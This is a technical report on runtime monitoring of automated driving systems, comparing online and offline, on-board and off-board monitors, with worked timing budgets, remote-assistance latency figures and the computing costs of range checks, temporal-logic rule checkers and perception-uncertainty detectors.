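# Online and offline monitoring of autonomous vehicles: computation, data storage and effects on safety

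## What a monitor is, and what online, offline, on-board and off-board mean

Monitoring an autonomous vehicle means checking its behaviour in use against a stated requirement. Online monitoring happens during the drive, and a computer on the vehicle can do it quickly enough for the car to brake or pull over when something goes wrong. Offline monitoring happens afterwards, on recorded data, so engineers can use as much time and computing power as they want. Online monitoring requires computing power on the vehicle, and a false alarm can itself cause an accident, for example by making the car brake hard for no reason. Offline monitoring requires data storage and transfer, and its results come too late to change the event being checked.

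### How an automated vehicle drives, and why it can still fail

The system to be checked is the automated driving system, or ADS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains EU approval rules, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis under specified conditions. The driving task includes steering, braking, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Some of this work happens over milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and some over seconds, such as deciding whether to overtake. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5 and uses the term ADS for levels 3 to 5, where the system drives instead of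 a person.

An ADS runs in a loop. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes the loop in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Perception software turns raw sensor data into a list of detected objects and an estimate of the vehicle's own position. An ADS also has to predict where other road users will be in a few seconds. Planning software then computes a trajectory, which is a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. Control software converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration commands, in steps of about 0.03 seconds. The vehicle moves, and its new state feeds back into the start of the loop. An error in one step can affect the steps after it. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner may plan a path through that pedestrian, and the controller may follow it perfectly.

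Designers build an ADS for particular conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city except in heavy snow. According to FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), a European taxonomy entry based on ISO vocabulary, the vehicle needs a fallback when it leaves its ODD or when a failure affects its ability to drive. An ADS with no human driver to hand over to must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The two simplest manoeuvres for reaching that state, according to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), are a straight stop and a stop in the lane, so the vehicle can still be standing in traffic.

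Manufacturers test all of this before release, but some failures still get through. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the ODD itself, because any finite description of the world leaves something out. For example, the law bars cyclists and pedestrians from many highways, so the designers of a highway system may forget them, but a cyclist will eventually appear on the highway. Even within the described conditions, there are far too many combinations of weather, road and other people's behaviour to test, so testers pick typical scenarios and leave the rest untested.

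Machine learning makes this worse because a neural network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples rather than a written specification, and it can be wrong with high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, that encounters a dog crossing the road. The network cannot classify the dog correctly because its categories do not include dogs. A pedestrian detector trained on summer images may also fail on people in winter coats.

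*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into operation. The advantage is that whoever writes a monitor has to specify only the requirement and does not have to foresee each situation. For example, the requirement "do not drive into things" covers both dogs and overturned trucks, provided that some sensor detects them.

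### The parts of a monitor

A monitor is a component or process that observes a system's inputs, internal states or outputs and checks whether a stated property holds. A full description of a monitor includes what it observes, which property it checks, what form its verdict takes, and who or what acts on that verdict.

For example, a vehicle may be required to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The monitor observes the vehicle's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them many times a second. A sequence of such observations in time order is called a trace.

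A computer can check whether a vehicle is keeping a "safe distance" only if the term is defined exactly. One definition is a gap that would let the vehicle stop in time if the car ahead braked hard. The gap must be at least vr + (v² − f²)/2b, where v is the vehicle's speed, f is the speed of the car ahead, r is the delay before the vehicle starts braking, and b is the deceleration that both cars can manage. If v is 20 metres per second, f is 15 metres per second, r is half a second and b is 5 metres per second squared, the required gap is 27.5 metres, so a gap of 30 metres is enough. If the car ahead were travelling at 13 metres per second, the required gap would rise to 33.1 metres, and a gap of 30 metres would be a violation.

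Another engineer might use time to collision, which the European Commission defines, for two cars in line, as the gap divided by the difference in speed. In the failing case that is 30/7, or about 4.3 seconds, so a monitor with an alarm threshold of, say, two seconds would raise no alarm. The two monitors give opposite verdicts on the same trace, although both check a reasonable interpretation of "keep a safe distance". Much of the argument about monitor quality is really about which property to check.

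The source of the monitor's observations matters as much. Ferreira and colleagues explain that, for an industrial robot, a laser can measure the distance to any obstacle and the monitor can compare it with the robot's braking distance. On a road, a simple laser signal does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, and a vehicle that stopped for every sensed object would hardly be usable. The richer information comes from cameras and neural networks, the very components whose reliability is in doubt. If the safe-distance monitor takes its gap from the ADS's own list of objects, and perception has missed the car ahead, the monitor will measure a seemingly safe gap to something further down the road.

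During a drive, a monitor has only the trace so far, so it cannot always give a verdict of true or false. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) explains that an online monitor classically gives one of three verdicts after each new observation: true, false, or "don't know yet". For the rule "the vehicle always keeps a safe distance", a single violation makes the verdict permanently false. The verdict cannot become true while the car is still driving, because the car might yet break the rule. The strict verdict therefore stays at "don't know yet" throughout a faultless trip, so a practical monitor checks only whether the distance is safe at the current moment.

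For some properties, a monitor can never reach a definite verdict. One example is "After every fault the vehicle eventually slows down", because however long the monitor has waited, the vehicle might still slow down, and another fault might follow. Researchers call a property monitorizable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would decide it. Adding a deadline, such as "within two seconds", makes this example monitorizable. The 2025 paper instead uses a monitor that always outputs true or false, with a level of confidence.

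Someone or something then has to act on the monitor's verdict. If the monitor finds that the vehicle has broken the safe-distance rule, the vehicle might brake, a remote operator might see a warning, or an engineer might change the software a month later. Ferreira and colleagues use the term "safety monitor" only for components that both check a safety property and trigger the correction.

The EU rules use "monitoring" in another sense. They list "monitoring the driving environment" as part of the driving task, meaning that the ADS has to detect and recognise what is on the road. In this report, a monitor checks the ADS that performs that task.

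### Online, offline, and the case people confuse

The definitions come from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running programs against exact specifications. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the terms as follows.

In offline monitoring, the running system only writes its relevant events to a log. A separate monitor reads the log and produces a verdict after the system has stopped or once enough events have been recorded. The monitor can read the log backwards, or back and forth, which some properties require. For example, an engineer who finds that the gap between two vehicles became dangerously small can work back through the log to when it began to shrink. Offline monitoring adds only the work of logging to the running system, but it detects problems late.

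An online monitor runs alongside the system. It takes in events as they occur and makes decisions from those received so far. It can detect a violation early enough for a repair, but it always adds some overhead to the running system.

Online monitors differ in whether the system waits for them. In synchronous monitoring, the system holds each event until the monitor approves it. Cassar and colleagues give the example of a payment system in which users must log in before making a transaction, and the monitor blocks any transaction that breaks this rule. In a car, a steering or braking command would reach the wheels only after the monitor had approved it. In asynchronous monitoring, the system copies each event into a buffer and carries on, while the monitor works through the buffer at its own pace. In intermediate designs, the system waits only at chosen checkpoints, or only for events that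 could directly break the rule, which in the payment system means transactions but not logins.

The analogy between payments and driving is limited because a payment can be delayed, while a car keeps moving even when its software is waiting. At 20 metres per second, it travels 60 centimetres in a single 0.03-second control step.

An asynchronous online monitor reads a trace event by event while the trace is still growing, whereas an offline monitor reads a trace that is already stored. People often mistake asynchronous monitoring for offline monitoring because in both cases the system doesn't wait for the monitor, and the verdict may come after the harm. Under the survey's definition, an offline monitor can start once enough events are on record, so if a vehicle saved its log every ten minutes and a monitor then read each finished file, that would count as offline monitoring even with the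 vehicle still on the road.

Often the same check can run online or offline. Ishii compared Autoware's controller with a mathematical model that he had proved keeps the vehicle close to its planned path. The proof applies to the real software only while certain conditions hold, for example that acceleration stays within bounds and the next waypoint lies near the expected arc. He ran Autoware through 163 simulated driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, logged the controller's data, and afterwards used a script to check the conditions on short stretches of each log. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, in the simpler of two simulators, the vehicle met every condition and reached its waypoint in 83.9% of the stretches. In another 1.1%, it broke a condition but still reached the waypoint. In both simulators and at every tolerance he tried, whenever the vehicle met all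 the conditions, it reached the waypoint. This was offline monitoring, but Ishii notes that the check is light enough to run online. A monitor could judge the conditions at each step, before it is known whether the vehicle will reach the waypoint.

In other cases, online and offline monitoring call for different algorithms. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) applies an online and an offline method to the same specification, using sensor readings that contain errors. The offline method, which uses the general-purpose constraint solver Z3, was consistently slower. Its running time appeared to grow exponentially with the length of the trace, while the online method's grew in proportion to it. Offline analysis can therefore take more computing time than online monitoring, but the vehicle does not need the result while driving.

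### When and where are separate questions

"Online" and "offline" describe when a monitor runs, and "on-board" and "off-board" describe whether it runs on the vehicle or somewhere else. Either timing can go with either location, so there are four combinations.

| | Online: during the drive | Offline: from a stored record |
|---|---|---|
| **On-board** | A safety check that can make the vehicle brake | A self-check of the trip log while the vehicle is parked |
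| **Off-board** | A remote operations centre with a live feed | Analysis of logs in a data centre |

*SENTIL* (2026), which presents a monitoring tool of the same name, demonstrates on-board, online monitoring during a real drive. A Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, was placed in the trunk of an autonomous vehicle and checked live sensor data against 60 specifications for two hours on public roads. It found 23 violations. In three of them, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision had dropped below its threshold as the car merged into dense traffic.

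Staff at a remote operations centre also work during the drive, supporting driverless vehicles over a data link. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, calls this work remote assistance and has issued guidance on how to train and assess the staff (AVSC, 2026). Under the EU rules, a remote operator may not drive the vehicle, but may tell the ADS to start the manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, or may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed while the vehicle stands still. Some of the work is not monitoring, such as responding to a vehicle's request for help with a blocked lane. But an operator who watches the live feed, decides that a vehicle is behaving wrongly and orders it to stop is a human online monitor working off-board.

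The parked self-check gets less attention. After a robotaxi returns to its depot, its own computer could go through the day's log and compare the braking the controller commanded at each stop with the braking the car produced. This might reveal a gradual decline in the brakes that shows up across a hundred stops but not in any single one. The check is offline because it uses a stored record, but no data leaves the vehicle.

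The familiar form of offline monitoring is analysis in a data centre. Marko and colleagues want engineers to use it to find faults and security weaknesses, and to extract real traffic scenarios for later tests. They also point out that much the same information about the vehicle's condition must be available in real time for safe driving decisions.

Comparisons of online and offline monitoring usually set an on-board safety check against analysis in a data centre. The two differ in both when and where the monitoring happens, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one difference to the other. The need to transfer data depends on where the monitor runs. A remote operations centre needs data sent from the vehicle even though it works online, while a parked robotaxi that analyses its own recordings on board avoids the transfer. The parked robotaxi also has the benefit of hindsight, which depends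 on when the monitor runs and does not require a data centre.

### Recording and offline testing

A recorder stores a trace without producing a verdict, so a vehicle can log everything it does without anyone monitoring it. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft UN rules require a recorder on the vehicle and separately require the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles in service and report on them. The European Commission, however, defines "in-service monitoring" as data collected to get evidence of safety in the field, which under the definition used here is an input to monitoring rather than monitoring itself.

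"Offline" has other meanings too. Ferreira and colleagues apply it to safety measures taken before deployment, such as preventing and removing faults. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), an offline verdict is one from model checking, a design-time method that covers every possible execution of a system model, whereas a monitor checks only the one execution it observes. Machine-learning engineers use "offline testing" to mean running a model on a stored dataset and scoring its answers, often in contrast to testing it in a simulated or real drive. Scoring a perception network's labels for ten thousand archived street images is an offline test in this sense. Offline monitoring would instead check the log of a car's past trips, for example to see whether it kept a safe distance from other vehicles.

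## How quickly a warning must come to prevent harm

A warning can prevent harm only if there is enough time to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision before harm becomes unavoidable. This can leave the monitor less than half a second in an emergency stop, or most of an hour when a fault develops slowly.

### The time budget for an emergency stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pallet falls off a lorry and comes to rest 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which here is 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. The car can therefore travel another 11.25 metres, which takes 0.75 seconds, before it must be braking fully. For any stationary obstacle at distance d, the time available before full braking is d/v − v/2a.

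Now suppose that perception misses the pallet, but a monitor compares the raw laser measurements with the ADS's list of objects and finds the discrepancy. If the vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to decide to brake and the brakes need another 0.25 seconds to reach full force, the monitor has 0.4 seconds to issue a warning.

The monitor spends part of that time waiting for data. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, warn that even full braking may not avoid a collision if a monitor detects a missed object too late, and give the example of a perception system that processes 10 frames per second. At that rate, up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the first frame shows the pallet. A monitor that waits for three frames in a row, so as not to react to a single bad measurement, may get the third only after 0.3 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds for computation. Waiting for a fourth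 frame would leave no time for it.

A late warning can still make a collision less severe. If the car starts braking t seconds too late, it hits the pallet at a speed of √(2avt), which is 4.2 metres per second for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 6 metres per second for 0.2 seconds. A car that never braked would hit the pallet at 15 metres per second, with about six times the energy it would have at 6 metres per second.

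The time available depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. At 10 metres per second, the car in the example would have almost 2.2 seconds before it had to be braking fully. At 20 metres per second, it would need 33 metres to stop, so no monitor, however fast, could prevent the collision by braking.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The fault handling time interval is the time to detect the fault plus the time to react and reach a safe state. It must be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

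Engineers can usually record exactly when a fault occurs, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* points out that they decide subjectively when the hazardous event begins. In the pallet example, an unbraked car would hit the pallet after 2 seconds, so an engineer who counts the impact as the hazardous event gets an interval of 2 seconds. But braking can prevent the impact only if it starts within the first 0.75 seconds, so a monitor has to meet that limit however the engineer defines the hazardous event.

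The vehicle's design also affects how much of the interval is left for detection. When a function is spread over many components, their delays add up. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that moving the work to one central computer can shorten the delay, but makes that computer a single point of failure. A vehicle that has to keep driving after a failure needs a backup system, and switching to it also takes time. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), the logic that chooses between the main system and the backup must complete the switch within the fault-tolerant time interval.

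### The same sum for a slow hazard

Suppose dirt is building up on a camera. A clean camera lets the car recognise obstacles 90 metres away, and the dirt shortens that range by one metre every minute. If the car's whole reaction takes 0.75 seconds, it needs to see at least 30 metres ahead at 15 metres per second, as in the pallet example. The range falls to that distance after an hour. If the car needs five minutes to decide what to do and drive to a safe stopping place, the monitor has 55 minutes to give a warning, about 8,000 times as long as it had for the pallet.

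With that much time, a monitor can compare thousands of frames, check the camera against other sensors or send the image to a person for review. If the trip lasts only 20 minutes, even checking the stored record at the depot would be soon enough. Slowing to 10 metres per second adds another 14 minutes, because the vehicle then needs to see only about 16 metres ahead.

The time available for a warning can differ even between faults of the same type. Dirt can build up on a camera gradually, but a passing lorry can also cover it with mud in an instant, and then the vehicle may have only a fraction of a second to respond. A monitor that averages over ten minutes of images would detect the gradual dirt in plenty of time but the mud far too late.

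### Why some verdicts come late on any computer

Some delays come from the rule itself. For example, a rule might require a car to yield within three seconds of a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing, where yielding means slowing to 5 metres per second or less. A monitor can report that the car has obeyed the rule as soon as it has slowed enough. If the car does not slow enough, the monitor must wait until the three seconds are over, because the car might still comply. A car travelling at a steady 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in that time. A faster computer would reduce only the processing time after the three seconds have passed.

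The monitor can raise the alarm earlier if it also accounts for the car's physical limits. Slowing from 15 to 5 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared takes 1.67 seconds. If the car is still travelling at 15 metres per second after 1.33 seconds, it can no longer comply with the rule, and the monitor can raise the alarm then.

Another solution is to choose a rule that the car breaks before harm becomes unavoidable. The safe-distance rule from the previous section includes both the reaction delay and the braking distance, so the car breaks it while there is still room to stop.

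Missing data causes a similar delay. When an expected sensor message does not arrive, the receiving program cannot immediately distinguish a late message from a lost one. *Maxwait* (2026), a paper on timing in programs that run across several computers, describes an emergency-braking program that combines radar with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The programmer sets a maximum waiting time, and a timer starts the program's reaction whether or not both messages have arrived. The program therefore detects a missing message within a known time, even if the whole network has failed, as long as its own computer still works. But waiting 0.1 seconds would use a quarter of the time available to the monitor in the pallet example, and with a much shorter limit the program would treat many slow messages as lost.

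### Monitoring the present, the near past and the near future

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes combining three kinds of online monitoring, each covering a different period. It illustrates the idea with a model whose output should stay between two limits.

Present-time monitoring checks the current value and detects an output that has crossed a limit. Near-past monitoring checks a window of recent values and detects anomalies, such as an output that starts to oscillate, which may be an early sign of failure even if each value is acceptable. Near-future monitoring follows the trend and detects an output that is still within the limits but will cross one in the next few steps.

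Kaakai and Raffi look beyond the present because, in a well-designed system, one wrong output should not cause an accident by itself. Errors that persist are more dangerous because they make several failures more likely to coincide. But at 10 frames per second, a monitor that needs ten frames to recognise an oscillation takes one second, which is fast enough for dirt that builds up gradually on a camera but too slow for the pallet. Near-future monitoring can gain time by raising the alarm before the violation.

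So far, the evidence for this proposal is thin. Kaakai and Raffi report results only for present-time monitoring; the near-past and near-future monitors were still under development. The results come from a weld-inspection task at the carmaker Renault, where a neural network assesses photographs of welds on rear axles. The monitor checked whether the photographs were too dark, too bright or too blurred for the network to be reliable. LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated it on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the seriously degraded images, depending on the image defect, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. A factory can also recheck a weld after an alarm, whereas a car in traffic may have to act on the first alarm.

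### Buying time with prediction

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested a monitor that forecasts a safety metric, a number that shows how close the system is to violating a requirement. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the metric was the aircraft's distance from the centreline minus the permitted 5 metres, so zero or above means a violation. The monitor receives recent values of the metric, recent outputs of the neural network that guides the aircraft, and conditions such as cloud cover. It raises an alarm if the forecast reaches zero at any point in the chosen period ahead.

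Sharifi and colleagues also tested the method on a car that had to keep to its lane. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately of the four forecasting models they compared. It did best when it looked ahead only as far as the system's minimum reaction time, which is the shortest useful warning. They expected longer forecasts to be less accurate, as earlier studies had found.

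If a monitor misjudges the acceleration of the car in front by 1 metre per second squared, the error in that car's predicted position grows with the square of time, from about 0.1 metres after half a second to 0.5 metres after one second and 4.5 metres after three. The monitor can allow for this by assuming the worst plausible outcome. Sharifi and colleagues do so by forecasting a range of values with their probabilities and using the pessimistic end. This catches more real violations but also raises more false alarms.

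Both tests took place in simulators, where violations were common. In the test data, 52% of the taxiing scenarios included a violation of the centreline requirement. Violations are much rarer on real roads, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If one stretch of driving in a thousand contains a violation, a monitor that catches every violation but wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the other stretches will give about ten false alarms for each correct one.

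### Live monitoring from outside the vehicle

A remote operator has to fit more steps into the same time. The video must reach the operator, who must understand it and react, and the command must travel back to the vehicle.

The network is often a small part of the delay. For *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), Cauchi, Solida and colleagues drove a car around Modena in Italy at about 30 km/h while sending video over 5G. The network typically took 18 to 20 milliseconds. Capturing, encoding and displaying the video took another 150 to 160 milliseconds, measured separately in a laboratory. They consider the total workable for remote driving, although it exceeds the 100 to 150 milliseconds they give as the usual target.

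Their total covers only the time until the picture appears on the operator's screen. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, also measured the delay between the operator turning a steering wheel and the wheel turning in a parked car. The two delays together came to about 500 milliseconds, excluding human reaction time. They attribute about 120 milliseconds to the camera and 270 to the car's steering mechanism. They attribute only 10 to 15 milliseconds in each direction to the network, so a faster network would hardly have reduced the total.

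But these are typical delays, and a safety monitor also has to work when the connection is bad. Cauchi and colleagues found that often only about 90% of packets arrived in dense streets and at complex intersections, and that the connection had gaps on part of the route. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) found that in Minneapolis, handovers of the connection from one cell to another could increase the delay of sensor data by up to 85%. The paper concluded that streaming one camera was feasible in most situations, but that the occasional long delays were a safety concern.

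A connection can also drop completely. In measurements of commercial 5G on aerial vehicles, *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?* (2026) found that data stopped flowing for at least a second after 16.9% of handovers, even though the network had recorded them as successful. The median outage lasted about 2.2 seconds. The rate may differ for cars at street level, but in 2.2 seconds the car in the pallet example would travel 33 metres and hit the pallet.

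The operator's reaction usually takes the longest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies in which drivers take over from an automated system, found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, from the UK government, gives 3 to 20 seconds for a driver to understand the situation after a takeover request. Those drivers were in the car. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds.

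The typical delays are about 0.17 seconds for the video, 2.72 seconds for the person to respond and 0.04 seconds for the command to reach the car's controls. They total about 2.9 seconds, but the car would have hit the pallet after 2 seconds. Even with the fastest study's mean response time of 0.69 seconds, the total would be 0.9 seconds, which exceeds the 0.75-second limit even without counting the time the brakes take to respond. The person would also have to notice the pallet unprompted, whereas the drivers in the takeover studies typically responded to a request.

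Replacing the person with software in a data centre would remove the largest delay, and on a good connection the warning could then arrive in time. But the software might not get the data it needs. Fezeu and colleagues calculate that four cameras and one lidar produce about 309 megabits per second, while the best of the three mobile networks they tested averaged 77.7 megabits per second for uploads. A two-second outage would also make the warning too late. Off-board software could provide an additional check, but the vehicle cannot depend on it for emergency braking.

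### What remote staff can still do

Robotaxi companies do not use remote staff to prevent imminent collisions. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. In its letter, Waymo explained that the ADS handles collision avoidance itself and that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a vehicle requests it. Waymo's remote staff answer requests and do not continuously watch vehicles. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

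*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' answers, found no research or federal standard establishing how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. May Mobility reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds and Zoox reported 333 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla provided no figures.

If they have several seconds, remote staff can suggest a path around an obstacle, approve a manoeuvre or tell a vehicle with a dirty camera to pull over. After a crash, they can contact the police and arrange towing. They can control a vehicle directly only at very low speed. According to its letter, Tesla allows this as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training. During a total delay of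 2.9 seconds, a vehicle travels about 2.6 metres at 2 miles per hour and 13 metres at 10, so it has to detect obstacles itself even at these speeds.

The vehicle must also stay safe when it gets no remote response. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if a remote specialist does not respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's vehicles come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection while staff are helping them. This requires an on-board monitor that checks the connection and determines how long to wait before treating it as lost. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff object that this safeguard assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without advice, even though it may have requested help because it could not determine how to proceed.

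Delay also means that advice may be out of date when it arrives. The companies reply that the ADS checks each suggestion against current conditions and rejects unsafe ones. Markey's office disputes this, citing a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The office asks whether a slow connection contributed but presents no evidence that it did.

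## The computing a vehicle needs to monitor itself

Remote staff and data centres respond too slowly for emergencies, so a vehicle has to run its most urgent monitors on the onboard computer that also drives it. The computation these monitors need ranges from a few comparisons per sensor reading to running a language model with billions of parameters.

### Range and plausibility checks

A range check compares a reading with fixed limits. For example, a speed sensor on a city robotaxi should never report 90 metres per second. A plausibility check compares the reading with other information the vehicle has, such as the previous reading. If the reported speed rises from 15 to 16 metres per second within 0.03 seconds, the car would have to be accelerating at 33 metres per second squared. No ordinary car can do that, so the sensor is probably faulty.

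For each signal, the monitor stores the limits and the last reading, and does one subtraction, one division and a few comparisons. Monitoring a thousand signals would take a few tens of kilobytes of memory and almost no processor time.

A monitor can check whole images similarly, by computing the brightness, contrast and noise of each frame and comparing them with typical values from the training images. This takes one or two passes over the pixels. Ferreira and colleagues cite one such method, which detects water droplets in driving images. They consider these methods good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but not subtler changes, such as a kind of object absent from the perception network's training data.

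### Temporal-logic rules

Some rules cover a stretch of time, such as "the gap has stayed above 10 metres for the past 10 seconds". Temporal logic is a notation for writing such rules exactly, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *SENTIL* uses a version that produces a margin as well as a verdict, and a negative margin means the rule is violated. For "the gap is above 10 metres", the margin is the gap minus 10 metres. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the time window, and for "eventually", it is the largest.

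At 85 readings per second, a 10-second window holds 850 readings. SENTIL keeps a list of only those that could still become the minimum, so it doesn't have to search all 850 after every new reading. Suppose the gap measures 14, 12, 13 and 11 metres in turn. When the 12 arrives, the monitor discards the 14, because the 12 is smaller and will stay in the window longer. It keeps the 13, because the 12 will leave the window first. When the 11 arrives, it discards the 12 and the 13. Each reading enters and leaves the list only once, so the average work per reading stays the same however long the window is. The list never holds more than 850 readings, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bytes each.

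Rules about probabilities take more computation to check. To check that the probability of avoiding a collision is at least 99%, SENTIL first estimates how large the sensors' errors usually are. It then generates many possible versions of the true situation, evaluates the rule on each and counts how many satisfy it. To estimate the true probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of being wrong, it needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) versions. With δ at 5%, it needs 738 versions to be accurate to within five percentage points and 18,445 to be accurate to within one.

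In SENTIL's two-hour road test, the Raspberry Pi had to evaluate all 60 rules within 11.76 milliseconds, before the next reading arrived. It took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at most. The computer cost about $55, used 12.3 megabytes of memory and drew less than 4 watts. It evaluated the rules one after another, at about 0.16 milliseconds each, so five more rules would have pushed the slowest cycle past the deadline. The Pi received lists of detected objects and summaries of the laser data, so these figures leave out the much larger amount of computing that perception requires.

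How fast a vehicle can check its readings depends on the software as well as the hardware. In a simulated drive with 500 readings per second, the monitoring tool SENTIL took a median of 0.64 milliseconds per reading. An older tool, RTAMT, took 47 milliseconds, so it could check only about 20 readings per second.

A rule checker can also correct commands before they take effect. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) placed a checker between a faulty simulated cruise control and the car. Its rule was that the car must stay more than 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Once a second, the checker reads the car's speed, acceleration and gap, and uses equations of motion to calculate what will happen before the next reading. It can then pass on the controller's command, delay it, block it or insert its own. In their example, the checker blocked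 a command to accelerate when the gap was 79 metres and ordered the car to slow down 1.67 seconds later.

On a laptop, the program took an average of 4.67 milliseconds to check each command. The command has to wait for the check, so this time adds to the control loop's delay, but it would fit within one of Autoware's 30-millisecond control steps. The example is small, with only 16 commands and one other vehicle.

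### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Rules like these depend on the perception network's output, so some monitors check the network or its input images for signs that the output is unreliable.

The method that needs the least computing raises an alarm when the confidence scores the network already produces are too low. This adds almost no computing or memory use. Ferreira and colleagues found that such methods show promise for detecting new kinds of objects and altered images, but do worse at detecting the network's actual mistakes.

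Another method monitors one of the network's hidden layers. The monitor records which neurons are active during training, then checks on the road whether a new image produces a familiar pattern. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, storing all their values for one image takes about 16 kilobytes, but recording only which ones are active takes 512 bytes. Choosing the right layer is difficult. Monitoring several layers avoids the choice but takes more computing time.

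An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It learns to do this well for ordinary driving scenes, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. The vehicle has to run this additional network on every frame and keep its parameters in memory.

Repeating the perception step takes even more computing. Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by running the perception network several times on the same image, switching off different neurons at random each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary. Twenty runs take about twenty times as much computing as one. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues judged that the available shortcuts for estimating uncertainty were still too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical use, though they expected this might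 change soon.

Temporal rules can also work directly on images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a network called an encoder to turn each frame into a list of numbers, or embedding. Similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. The monitor measures the distance between the current frame's embedding and those of stored reference images, then applies a temporal rule to the distances. In one example, a robot gripper must not hold an object, and the reference images show it empty. Over four frames, the distance grows from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the gripper breaks the rule in that frame.

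Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on robot tasks, but the reference images for a car might show flooded roads. If each embedding had 1,000 numbers, a hundred reference images would need about 400 kilobytes, and comparing a frame with all of them would take about 100,000 subtractions. Running the encoder takes almost all the computation. A vehicle whose perception network already produces suitable embeddings could avoid most of this computation, but an error in that network could then cause errors in the monitor too.

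### Learned failure predictors

A learned failure predictor uses the ADS's recent behaviour to estimate whether an accident is coming. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents one called FusionMonitor. It reads messages that the parts of the ADS already exchange: the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the planned trajectory and the control commands. Small neural networks turn each kind of message into a list of numbers, and another network combines the lists into a summary of the current frame. FusionMonitor then joins the five latest summaries, taken at 20 frames per second, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds.

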